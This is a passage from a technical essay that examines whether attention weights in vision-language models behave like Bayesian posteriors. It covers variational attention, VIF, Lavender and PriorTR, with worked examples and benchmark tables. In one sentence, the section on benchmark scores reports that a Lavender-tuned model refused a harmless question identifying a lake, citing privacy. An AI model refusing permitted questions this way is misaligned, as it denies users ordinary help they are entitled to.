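The distribution p(z | x, q) is the attention weights, which the model computes without the answer. A separate inference network, which receives the correct answer during training, produces r. The first term on the right is the average log-probability of the correct answer when the region is drawn from r, so it is higher when r puts more weight on regions that predict the answer well. The KL term penalises the difference between r and the attention weights, which keeps r close to them and also pulls them towards regions that turned out to explain the answer.

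In the car and van example, the true posterior after the answer "red" put 0.74 on the van. If r equals this posterior, the first term is −0.70 and the penalty is 0.42, so the bound is −1.12, which equals the log-likelihood. If r puts everything on the van, the first term is −0.22 and the penalty is 1.20, and the bound drops to −1.43. If r copies the attention weights, the penalty is zero and the bound is −1.57 again. Deng and colleagues point out that hard attention is this last case.

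They tried these objectives on VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs. An object detector proposed up to 36 regions, and the model had a single attention step. With so few regions, the exact likelihood can also be computed by making one prediction per region and averaging the predictions. All the models except soft attention answered test questions this way, without the inference network.

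| Training method | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Answer score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 1.76 | 58.93 |
| Exact likelihood | 1.69 | 60.33 |
| Hard attention, all regions computed | 1.78 | 57.60 |
| Hard attention, one region sampled | 1.82 | 56.30 |
| Variational attention, all regions computed | 1.69 | 58.44 |
| Variational attention, one region sampled | 1.75 | 57.52 |

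The exact method beat soft attention on both likelihood and answer score, so treating attention as a hidden variable does no harm and probably helps. Hard attention did worse than soft attention even without sampling noise, which suggests that its loose bound is the cause. Variational attention matched the exact method's likelihood, but its answers scored slightly below soft attention's. In German-to-English translation, variational attention beat soft attention on both likelihood and translation quality.

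The translation experiments also show how much the spread of the weights depends on the objective. The average entropy was 1.24 for soft attention, 0.82 for the exact likelihood, 0.54 for variational attention and 0.05 for hard attention. Such a low value for hard attention would be expected, because its bound favours putting all the weight on one option. Reading entropy as uncertainty would suggest that the hard model was almost always certain of the source word, although it translated worst of the four.

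Even with the exact likelihood, the attention weights are beliefs about the model's own predictions. If someone asks what colour the fire engine is, every region may predict "red" equally well, because the model can guess the answer from the question alone. The posterior after the answer then equals the weights before it, and the model learns nothing from the example about where the fire engine is. The VQA scores measure whether the answers are correct, not how often the favoured region contained the evidence.

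### A distribution over the weights

The Bayesian attention modules of Fan and colleagues treat the attention weights themselves as unknown. For each key, the module draws a positive random number whose mean is the exponential of the usual attention score, then divides each number by their total so that the weights sum to one. The training objective combines a likelihood term with a KL penalty for departing from a prior computed from the keys. In visual question answering (VQA), the module does not receive the answer as input, even in training, so the same distribution can be used at test time.

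Fan and colleagues added the module to MCAN, a VQA model with many attention layers and heads. On the original images, accuracy was practically the same with the module (67.02%) as with ordinary attention (66.95%). When they added random noise to the image features, accuracy was 62.89% with the module and 61.25% with ordinary attention.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran each question several times with random variation and called the model certain if its top two answers differed significantly in probability. They then scored each model by the share of its answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On the original images, the ordinary model scored 70.04% and the Bayesian one 71.21%. On the noisy images, the scores were 65.34% and 66.75%. When asked which animal stood next to a giraffe in one image, annotators gave answers ranging from "antelope" to "mountain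 lion". The ordinary model answered "deer" and counted as certain, while the Bayesian one answered "cow" and counted as uncertain.

These gains more likely came from the KL penalty with its key-based prior than from random attention weights. With a fixed prior instead, accuracy on noisy images was only 61.60%. The random weights also varied too little to be a likely cause. The shape parameter of a Weibull distribution controls how much the random draws vary, and Fan and colleagues set it to 1,000 in the VQA runs, so each draw varied by only about 0.13% around its mean. In the four-region example, the car's weight of 0.76 would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Both models also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and probably supplied nearly all the variation in the uncertainty test.

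### Variational Information Flow

The models used so far are small by current standards and predate today's VLMs. In *From Attenuation to Attention*, Zhu and Feng (2026) introduce Variational Information Flow (VIF), which adds a variational module to LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. VIF is meant to restore focus on small details in the late layers, where they found that attention to the image becomes weak and diffuse.

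The module has two branches with the same design and separate parameters. The prior branch receives the image tokens and the question. The posterior branch also receives the correct answer, since a question alone may fit several parts of an image. Each branch outputs a Gaussian distribution over a hidden vector. During training, a KL penalty pulls the two distributions together, so the prior branch learns to approximate the posterior branch's output without seeing the answer. Only the prior branch is available after training, so even this model gives the user an attention map computed without the correct answer.

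A decoder turns the hidden vector into 16 Gaussian spots on the image grid, each with a centre, a width and a mixture weight. The module adds up the spots and applies a softmax to get a map that sums to one. It reads from layers 11, 13, 15 and 17, multiplies the resulting maps by a strength setting, and adds them to the attention weights in layers 25, 27, 29 and 31. It then rescales the weights to sum to one again. The training loss combines the usual answer loss, the KL penalty and a sparsity penalty, which favours a few small spots over many large ones.

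VIF's hidden variable is a vector that determines a map, whereas in Deng and colleagues' model it is the region itself. The map's values aren't posterior probabilities of regions. Suppose one spot has all the mixture weight and covers only the car in the four-region image. The sum of the spots is then 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, and the softmax turns this into 0.48 for the car and 0.17 for each of the other regions. These values are useful for steering attention, but the training objective doesn't require them to match how often the car contains the evidence.

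The method works well as an engineering tool. The table gives results on SEED-Bench (general questions about images), HR-Bench (very large photographs), V* (perception of tiny objects), and the RefCOCO validation set (the model's text scored against human descriptions of particular objects).

| Version | SEED-Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | V* | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.2 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 30.4 |
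| Full VIF | 70.8 | 44.8 | 36.8 | 50.8 | 34.3 |
| Without the answer-aware posterior | 69.2 | 42.3 | 34.3 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 68.2 | 36.8 | 32.9 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| Importance scores for text tokens too | 68.5 | 38.9 | 33.6 | 49.2 | 29.9 |
| Maps computed in the late layers | 68.2 | 39.1 | 33.0 | 49.7 | 30.7 |
| Middle-layer features added instead of maps | 68.3 | 39.3 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 29.8 |

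VIF's gains over LLaVA-1.5 are smaller on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes (61.9 to 62.8), and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images (58.1 to 59.9). The gains also shrink with a stronger starting model. When Zhu and Feng added the module to CoVT, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training in visual reasoning, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.5 on HR-Bench 4K, from 68.6 to 68.8 on HR-Bench 8K and from 77.5 to 79.0 on V*.

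The answer-aware posterior is the part of VIF closest to Bayesian inference. Removing it lowers every score, but most of the benefit remains. On HR-Bench 4K, the full method gains 8.7 points over LLaVA-1.5, compared with 6.2 without the posterior and only 0.7 without the sparsity penalty. Removing the sparsity penalty lowers scores more than removing the posterior on every benchmark in the table except V*. So a large part of VIF's success seems to come from forcing late-layer attention to concentrate on a few places, which could help whether or not the attention map is a belief.

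Zhu and Feng also report that the entropy of attention to the image fell from 5.36 to 3.23 over 500 examples, which they interpret as greater certainty. But the sparsity penalty directly favors concentrated maps, so entropy would probably have fallen even if the model had become no more certain about where to look.

### Transformers with a known posterior

None of these vision experiments compares attention weights with the correct posterior, because nobody knows it for a real photograph and question. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial text-like tasks for which they can calculate the posterior.

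In one task, each sequence comes from a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network reads some input–output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The correct posterior gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network can't memorise them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters produced predictions whose entropy was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. In another task, a hidden state jumps at random among five values and emits noisy symbols. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

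These networks therefore come very close to exact Bayesian inference. But the attention weights can't contain the whole posterior. At the first prediction in the mapping task, the sequence is a single input symbol, so the weight on it must be 1 in every head. The attention has zero entropy, while the correct posterior covers 20 outputs and has an entropy of 4.32 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues locate the posterior in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates, and in the vectors that attention passes on. Late in training, the outputs of attention spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the posterior's entropy, and the predictions became more accurate. The attention maps hardly changed over the same period, so the improvement in the posterior must lie outside the attention weights.

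They also trained simple probes to read the posterior's entropy from the residual stream before and after each part of a layer. They conclude from these probes that the feed-forward networks do most of the numerical updating and that attention mainly routes information. This result is hard to check because the relevant figure's caption describes both a rise and a fall in probe error as an improvement.

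Attention is still essential to the computation. Removing one head in the first layer damaged the mapping network far more than removing any other. A network for the hidden-state task that had no attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. In deeper layers, queries also align more closely with the keys of options that the evidence has not ruled out, as a belief would. However, Mamba, which has no attention weights, had an error of 0.024 bits on the hidden-state task, compared with 0.049 for a transformer, so a network can evidently track a posterior without producing an attention map.

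A follow-up paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), gives attention a larger role. It summarises the earlier work as having found attention weights within about 0.05 bits of the exact posteriors in KL divergence. That closeness is hard to reconcile with the first prediction in the mapping task, though it could hold for particular heads and positions.

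The follow-up examines ordinary language models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In the last layer, the value vectors line up along a direction that correlates with how uncertain the next word is. Disrupting this direction in one small model, Pythia-410M, did not cause a matching loss of Bayesian-like behaviour, so the direction appears to reflect uncertainty that the model computes elsewhere. Attention also sharpens with depth by different amounts in different architectures. Its entropy fell by about 86% in models with standard attention but only about 5% in a DeepSeek model with a compressed form of attention, so a researcher who used attention entropy to measure uncertainty would get very different results from the two designs.

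### What ordinary training leaves out

An ordinary VLM lacks the training signal that makes weights behave as beliefs in a hidden-variable model. Under the exact likelihood, raising a region's attention score changes the log-probability of the correct answer at a rate equal to

posterior after the answer − weight before the answer

In the example with the answer "red", the posterior minus the attention weight is 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44 for the van and 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 for the car. Each training example therefore pushes the weights towards the posterior, and these changes cancel out once the two agree on average.

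With soft attention, the rate is α_i g·(v_i − o), where α_i is the region's weight, v_i is its value vector and o is the weighted average of all the value vectors. The vector g is the direction in which moving o would make the correct answer more probable. A region therefore gains weight if its value vector pulls the average in a useful direction, even if that region alone would predict the answer badly. For example, if the car's vector is pushing the output too far, an attention sink with a value vector near zero would dilute it, and training would raise the sink's weight even though the sink contains no evidence.

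One result suggests that soft attention can come close to a hidden-variable model. Deng and colleagues took a translation model trained with soft attention and tested it as if the source word were a hidden variable. They predicted from each of the few highest-weighted words separately and averaged the predictions. Performance dropped only a little, but training with a hidden variable and testing with soft attention worked badly.

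That model chose among source words once for each word it generated. Deng and colleagues warn that the method may not scale to transformers, which repeat the choice in every head and layer. The kite photograph has 8,100 image tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B has 128 softmax heads. If each head picked one image token, there would be about 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations to average over for a single generated token.

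## The Bayesian argument for copying attention from an image generator

Zhu and Feng's module learned from correct answers where to attend. In *Diffusion Instruction Tuning*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues present Lavender, which instead trains a VLM to copy the attention of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They treat the attention of both networks as a posterior distribution and argue that Stable Diffusion's attention is closer to an ideal one.

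The derivation of Lavender's training loss is sound given its assumptions. The separate argument for using the generator's attention as the target reverses an inequality. Lavender still raises scores on most benchmarks, so the theory and the results need separate assessments.

### How Lavender works

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. At each step, cross-attention layers let every position in the image draw on the words of the prompt. If the prompt is "a red car on a road", the weights on the word "car" across all positions form a map for that word. The average of these maps over layers and steps tends to be highest where the car appears.

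Lavender needs such maps for existing photographs, so it uses inversion, which searches for inputs that make the generator approximately reproduce a given photograph. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, five inversion steps and ten generation steps, this takes about 20 seconds per image on one GPU. Lavender stores a 32×32 map for each word and never updates the generator.

On the VLM's side, they have to reduce the weights from many heads and layers to one map per word. Their preferred method adds a second set of query and key matrices to about a fifth of the layers, which produces extra attention weights A_d alongside the original ones. A small network called the Aligner then converts A_d into a single map. Training minimises

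L_VLM + λ · Σ ‖Aligner(A_d) − A_SD‖²

L_VLM is the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text. A_SD is the generator's map, and λ sets the weight given to matching the two maps. If the VLM's map for "car" is 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10 over the sky, tree, car and road, and the generator's is 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10, the squared differences add up to 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072.

The loss compares the generator's map with the Aligner's output, which can differ from the VLM's own attention weights. For example, the Aligner could learn to sharpen a diffuse map. Even if the output matched the target perfectly, the VLM's weights might not, although the example maps from Llama 3.2 do resemble the generator's after training.

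### Deriving the loss

The derivation applies Bayes' rule to the VLM's parameters θ. With D for the training data and A for the collection of generator maps, it is

p(θ | D, A) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(A | θ) · p(θ)

The first factor is the probability the VLM gives to the correct texts, and its negative logarithm is L_VLM. Multiplying the two factors assumes that the texts and the generator's maps are independent given θ.

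For the second factor, Jin and colleagues assume that the difference between the two models' maps is Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² at every position:

p(A | θ) ∝ exp(−Σ ‖difference‖² / 2σ²)

The negative logarithm of this is the squared difference divided by 2σ². Setting λ = 1/σ² gives the second term of the loss, apart from a factor of two that λ can absorb. A typical difference of 0.1 per position would mean λ = 100. The more closely someone expects the maps to agree, the larger λ should be. But the researchers suggest choosing λ by its effect on validation scores, so its value isn't a measured level of trust in the generator.

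The third factor is a flat prior, under which all parameter values are equally plausible, so it does not affect which parameters are best. Minimising the loss therefore finds the parameters with the highest posterior probability.

The Gaussian assumption can't be exactly true. Both maps sum to one, so the differences between them sum to zero, and the errors at different positions aren't independent. This simplification is common and does little harm here.

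The flat prior does more harm, because it gives no extra weight to parameters near those of the pretrained VLM. When the researchers updated all of Llama 3.2's parameters for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on a small set of captioned photographs, its score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, fell to 22.1, compared with 82.6 when they trained only the Aligner for the first three epochs. A prior centred on the pretrained parameters would be a Bayesian way to discourage such forgetting.

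This derivation does not include the ideal attention distribution. The noise model defines the generator's map as an imperfect copy of the VLM's map, with no assumption about whether either is right. The same algebra would justify copying randomly drawn maps. The case for Stable Diffusion's maps therefore depends on a separate argument in the paper's appendix.

### The ideal attention distribution

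The first version of the paper defines the ideal, p*, as the attention that minimises the VLM's expected loss:

p*(a | x, y) = argmin over a of E[L_VLM(x, y, θ)]

Here x is the image and y the text. The symbol a must be a vector of attention weights, such as (0.04, 0.10, 0.76, 0.10). But the loss on the right doesn't contain a, and an average over the whole dataset would give the same vector for every image. Presumably, a is meant to be the weights that let the VLM predict best for this image and text.

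When the paper compares maps, a is instead a single location, such as the car, and p(a | x, y) is the weight on that location. The entropy of a heatmap only makes sense with this second meaning. If a were the weight vector, the entropy of p(a | x, y) would be zero in any ordinary network, no matter how spread out the heatmap looked.

The version of *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 drops the formula for p*, but still assumes that the ideal attention minimises the VLM's loss and calls it a posterior. These requirements differ because attention that minimises the loss on a known answer is more extreme than the correct belief about where the answer came from. In the earlier example with the car and the van, "red" was most probable given the van, at 0.8. If the model averages the regions' predictions, weighted by attention, and the correct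 answer is "red", the loss is lowest with all the weight on the van, at −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The posterior after the answer puts 0.74 on the van, which gives a loss of 0.47.

The conflict is smaller if the weights can depend only on the image and question. They must then work for every answer that could be correct, and under the exact likelihood the best weights agree with the posteriors on average. But the paper's ideal depends on y, which includes the answer.

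### What each distribution takes as given

The appendix next applies Bayes' rule to attention itself. For the generator, the image is the output, so the posterior is

p(a | x, y) ∝ p(x | y, a) · p(a | y)

For the VLM, the answer is the output. With q for the question and r for the answer, the posterior is

p(a | x, q, r) ∝ p(r | x, q, a) · p(a | x, q)

Jin and colleagues expect the generator's likelihood to require more precise attention than a VLM needs. To reproduce a car in the right place, the generator has to connect the word "car" with that place, while a VLM can often describe a street scene from general features. This is a reasonable hypothesis about why the two networks might learn different attention maps.

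The paper compares the generator's p(a | x, y) with the VLM's p(a | x, q). The second expression leaves out the answer, so in the paper's notation it is the VLM's prior. Extra evidence usually narrows a distribution. In the car and van example, the answer reduces the entropy from 1.65 bits to 1.15 bits. A generator's posterior could therefore be sharper than a VLM's prior simply because it is conditioned on more evidence.

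The weights also measure something different from a belief about location. In Stable Diffusion, the queries come from the image and the keys from the words, so each image position divides its attention among the words. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) therefore uses these maps to approximate the probability of a text label given a pixel. A belief about where the car is would be the probability of a position given the word "car", and converting one into the other requires a prior over positions.

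Suppose the sky region gives 0.2 of its attention to the word "car", the tree 0.2, the car 0.8 and the road 0.4. Dividing each value by the total of 1.6 gives the car 0.50, which is its posterior if all four regions were equally probable beforehand. If the car had a prior of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, its posterior would be 0.67. The derivation doesn't specify such a prior.

Even a correct map for a word may not show where the evidence is. If a user asks what is parked next to the car, the map for "car" should highlight the car, but the answer is beside it. Words such as "how many" have no location in the image. The published version limits the ideal to "vision-centric tasks", which narrows the claim but doesn't connect the location of what a word names to the location of the evidence.

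### Why lower entropy doesn't mean closer to the ideal

To show that Stable Diffusion's attention is closer to the ideal, Jin and colleagues measured the entropy of attention maps on about 10,000 examples. It averaged 7.25 for three VLMs and 6.47 for Stable Diffusion. The unit is presumably bits, since natural logarithms would give at most 6.93 on a 32×32 grid. If so, the VLMs' maps are about as diffuse as an even spread over 152 of the 1,024 positions, compared with 89 for Stable Diffusion's.

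The argument then uses KL divergence. For any map p, the divergence from the ideal is

KL(p‖p*) = −Σ p log₂ p* − H(p)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when p puts weight on places that are improbable under the ideal. The second is the map's own entropy. The researchers assume either that the two models' cross-entropies are about equal, because both maps should be centred on the ideal, or that the difference in entropy outweighs the difference in cross-entropy. They conclude that the generator's map, which has the lower entropy, has the smaller divergence.

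The formula gives the opposite result. It subtracts entropy, so if the cross-entropies are equal, the map with lower entropy is farther from the ideal. With the measured averages, the generator's maps would be 0.78 bits farther from the ideal than the VLMs' maps. They would also be farther if the entropies differed by more than the cross-entropies did.

The following table compares five maps with an ideal that puts 0.70 on the car. The last column swaps the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.

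| Map | Sky | Tree | Car | Road | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL(map‖ideal) | KL(ideal‖map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the ideal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Two regions only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 0.48 | infinite |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Sharp, on the car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
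| Sharp, on the sky | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 3.18 | 2.33 | 2.56 |

The first two maps have the same cross-entropy. The first is the ideal, so its divergence is zero. The second is sharper and has a divergence of 0.48 bits (0.33 with natural logarithms). The last two maps have the same entropy, but one is close to the ideal and the other is far from it.

The published version repeats the step with the same inequality. The paper's own results also suggest that concentration is a poor guide. After training, the example maps from Llama 3.2 were more concentrated than the generator's, so by the entropy criterion the VLM would now be closer to the ideal than the target it had learned to copy. The researchers instead suggest that the maps differ because a VLM needs to understand the scene, while a generator needs pixel-level precision.

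The conclusion could still be true. A sharper map has lower entropy, and it is closer to the ideal when its cross-entropy is lower by an even larger amount, as with the sharp map on the car compared with the even one. For the measured averages, the generator's cross-entropy would have to be more than 0.78 bits lower. Showing this would require evidence that the generator puts its weight in better places, which entropy doesn't measure.

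The best repair is probably to use KL(ideal‖map) instead. The ideal's entropy is then the same for every map, so the ranking depends only on −Σ p* log₂ p. Researchers can estimate this without knowing p* for each image. They could collect questions for which people have marked where the evidence lies, record the weight each map gives to the marked place, and average the negative logarithms of those weights. A map would score badly if it put its weight in the wrong place or gave almost none to a place that sometimes holds the evidence. For this to work, the marked places would have to be the same hidden variable as in the claimed posterior.

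Other evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion's maps do contain good information about words and images. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) condenses the maps into a single score for how well a caption fits an image. On two benchmarks of fine visual distinctions, these scores beat a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by 5% (MMVP-VLM) and 2.1% (Winoground). This makes the generator a plausible teacher, but the test compares captions instead of locations and uses CLIP as its baseline, so it doesn't establish that the maps are closer to an ideal posterior than a VLM's attention is.

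### What Lavender improves

Jin and colleagues first tested Lavender on OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo, using seven benchmarks. After training on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, Lavender beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven, by 0.4% to 72%. After training on 50,000 images from the web, it did better on six and 2.2% worse on the seventh, which involves ranking hateful memes. During training on Flickr30k, better captions also correlated with a smaller difference between the VLM's attention maps and the generator's.

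The main experiments use Llama-3.2-11B, which has cross-attention layers, and about 130,000 training examples. The most informative baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the attention term. Both methods come in two forms, full fine-tuning of all parameters and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original parameters fixed. With LoRA, Lavender beat the original model on 19 of 20 benchmarks and beat ordinary fine-tuning on 18. With full fine-tuning, it beat each of them on 17.

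| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary LoRA | Lavender LoRA | Ordinary full | Lavender full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 82.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 80.8 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| MMBench, English (general) | 70.8 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 83.6 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 84.3 |
| HallusionBench (visual errors) | 36.3 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
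| CCBench (Chinese culture) | 30.6 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 48.0 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 49.1 |

The paper's headline gain is up to 30%. This seems to be relative to the original model, because among the 16 benchmarks with listed scores, Lavender's largest gain over ordinary LoRA fine-tuning is 14%, on ScienceQA. Most of that gain comes from avoiding the 9-point drop that ordinary fine-tuning caused, as Lavender raised the original model's score by only 1.1 points. On TextVQA and MMBench, Lavender improved on the original model by 7.3 and 10.5 points, much more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

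The largest gain over the original model was on WorldMedQA-V, a set of 568 multiple-choice medical questions with images in four languages. Llama's accuracy rose from 28% to 47%, a relative improvement of 68%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%. It's unclear why copying attention helped so much with medical scans, since the training images were mostly everyday photographs and text-rich pictures. The model may have become better at locating the relevant parts of an image, which is how the researchers interpret individual examples, but the accuracy figures don't test this.

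MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5, which has no separate cross-attention layers, gained much less. Lavender beat the original model on 16 of 20 benchmarks and beat ordinary fine-tuning on 15, with gains of at most about 4%. The model had already been trained on the same data, which may have left little room for improvement.

The ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, show that the choice of map matters. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 for 20 epochs and compared several ways of combining heads and layers on eight benchmarks. The learned combination did best overall, followed by adding the maps across layers. Simple means and maxima were in the middle, and multiplying the maps across layers did worst. The learned combination was second worst after five epochs and overtook the others later. The best results came from extra attention weights trained for this purpose, though one might expect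 a simple readout to suffice if the original weights were already the right posterior.

Aligning all eight cross-attention layers gave the best results overall, though not on every benchmark. The DocVQA score was 87.0 with all eight layers, compared with 30.0 to 62.1 with subsets. The HallusionBench score was lower with all eight layers (23.5) than with subsets (28.0 to 30.1).

### What the better scores are evidence for

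The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is good evidence that the generator's maps are a useful training signal for Llama 3.2. It's much weaker evidence that attention is a posterior, because the improvement has several other possible explanations. The extra term may limit forgetting, as the ScienceQA scores suggest. It may also transfer knowledge that Stable Diffusion acquired from its own training data, or help by making attention more concentrated, as the sparsity penalty seemed to do in VIF.

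Benchmark scores also depend on behaviour that has little to do with which parts of an image a model attends to. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, some of the Lavender-tuned model's errors were refusals. When asked whether a photograph showed the lake Lac du Salagou, it replied that it couldn't give information that might compromise the person's privacy.

Gains from attention training can be misleading. An earlier paper, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), examined HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to rely on image regions that people consider important. On VQA-CPv2, a test whose common answers differ from those in the training data, the baseline scored 40.1, while the published scores were 46.7 for HINT and 49.5 for SCR. But performance also improved when the researchers replaced the human judgements with random importance scores,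 which could not have taught the model where to look. This happened even when they drew new random scores in every epoch.

Those models were older and trained differently, so Lavender's gains may well have a better explanation. Researchers could test this with a similar control, training the VLM on Stable Diffusion's maps after swapping them between photographs, which would preserve the maps' entropy but remove the correct locations. Lavender's ablations vary the aggregation method, the layers and the training schedule, but always use each photograph's own maps.

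If swapped maps gave no improvement, the benefit would come from the locations. That still wouldn't show whether the weights are the right probabilities, because benchmark accuracy, like the deletion test, might not distinguish a map with a weight of 0.96 on the car from one with 0.76.

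## Measuring the prior: attention without a question

Jin and colleagues' derivation needed a prior over image positions but didn't specify one. Research on making VLMs faster suggests we could measure it by recording where attention goes before the model has processed the question, then comparing that with where it goes afterwards.

*Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind called PriorTR, which speeds up a VLM by deleting image tokens partway through the network. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* introduced an earlier method, FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they receive in an early layer and keeps the highest. Chen and colleagues write that such methods treat attention as the model's "approximate posterior belief", given the question. They object that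 a prior dominates this belief, because the model concentrates on certain prominent regions even without a question.

### How PriorTR works

The models that Chen and colleagues tested already place a separator between the image and the question, such as a newline in LLaVA-1.5 or a marker that closes the image in Qwen3-VL. Because tokens can't read from later ones, the separator's attention to the image can't depend on the question. PriorTR obtains both maps in a single pass:

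1. Run the model on the image, separator and question up to layer 2.
2. Combine the separator's attention to each image token across heads and rescale it to sum to one. This is the prior, Q.
3. Average the attention from the question's tokens to each image token, across tokens and heads, and rescale it in the same way. This is the posterior, P.
4. Give each image token the score P·log(P/Q). (A tiny constant added to P and Q inside the logarithm prevents division by zero.)
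5. Keep the K tokens with the highest scores, delete the rest from memory and run the remaining layers.

Suppose a simplified version of the kite photograph has four regions, and the question is "What colour is the kite?"

| Region | Q | P | P/Q | P·ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.091 |
| Kite | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.165 |
| Trees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |

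Raw attention ranks the sky first, and keeping only the top two regions would retain the sky and the trees but delete the kite. The question tripled the attention on the kite, but before the question was added, the sky had 12 times as much attention as the kite. The corrected score ranks the kite first and the sky last.

The four scores add up to the KL divergence from P to Q, which is 0.074 with natural logarithms. Keeping the highest scores preserves as much of this sum as possible. The factor P prevents tokens that receive almost no attention from ranking high on their ratio alone. A token whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 but a score of only 0.0023.

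### What the correction gains

Chen and colleagues tested PriorTR on twelve image benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5-7B and on five to nine with each of the other models. The table gives each model's average score as a percentage of its score with all image tokens. The strongest competing methods other than FastV were VisPruner, which also selects for variety among the tokens it keeps, and PDrop, which deletes tokens in several stages.

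| Model | Image tokens kept | FastV | Strongest other rival | PriorTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 192 of 576 | 89.8 | 98.5 (VisPruner) | 99.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 of 576 | 85.1 | 96.6 (VisPruner) | 98.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 of 576 | 70.7 | 91.7 (VisPruner) | 94.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 192 of 576 | 85.7 | 98.2 (PDrop) | 99.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 128 of 576 | 86.6 | 96.1 (VisPruner) | 98.0 |
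| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64 of 576 | 78.1 | 92.6 (VisPruner) | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.3% | 93.9 | 96.0 (VisPruner) | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 88.0 | 91.3 (VisPruner) | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.1% | 75.5 | 79.0 (VisPruner) | 87.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 320 of 2,880 | 86.3 | 86.5 (PDrop) | 92.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3% | 98.2 | not tested | 98.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 22.2% | 96.0 | not tested | 97.2 |
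| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1% | 87.5 | not tested | 93.2 |

PriorTR has the best average in every row, and its lead grows as the budget shrinks. With 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B processed the prompt 2.2 times as fast as with all 576 and completed about 1.8 times as many examples per second. But PriorTR didn't win on every benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisPruner beat PriorTR at all three budgets on POPE, which asks whether an object is present (80.4 to 76.3 with 64 tokens). With InternVL2.5, even FastV beat it at the two larger budgets on TextVQA.

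Most of the large gap between PriorTR and FastV seems to have little to do with the prior. FastV uses the attention of the last text token, while PriorTR averages over the whole question. Chen and colleagues also compared several scoring rules on five benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Ranking rule | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (separator only) | 90.9 | 79.3 | 59.9 |
| P (question only) | 93.7 | 86.7 | 74.5 |
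| log(P/Q) | 90.5 | 81.7 | 72.7 |
| P − Q | 93.5 | 87.6 | 76.9 |
| P·log(P/Q) | 95.8 | 91.5 | 84.5 |

On the same five benchmarks, FastV's scores with 64 tokens average about 68%. Switching from the last token to the whole question therefore adds about 18 of the 23 points between FastV and PriorTR, and the correction adds the other 5. With 32 tokens, the correction adds 10 points.

The map made without the question, Q, also beats FastV, 79% to 68%. A benchmark score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that a map identifies what the question is about. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) warns that such results may depend mostly on examples that pruning barely affects, and that gains on some questions can hide losses on others in the total score.

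### A correct posterior would not need correcting

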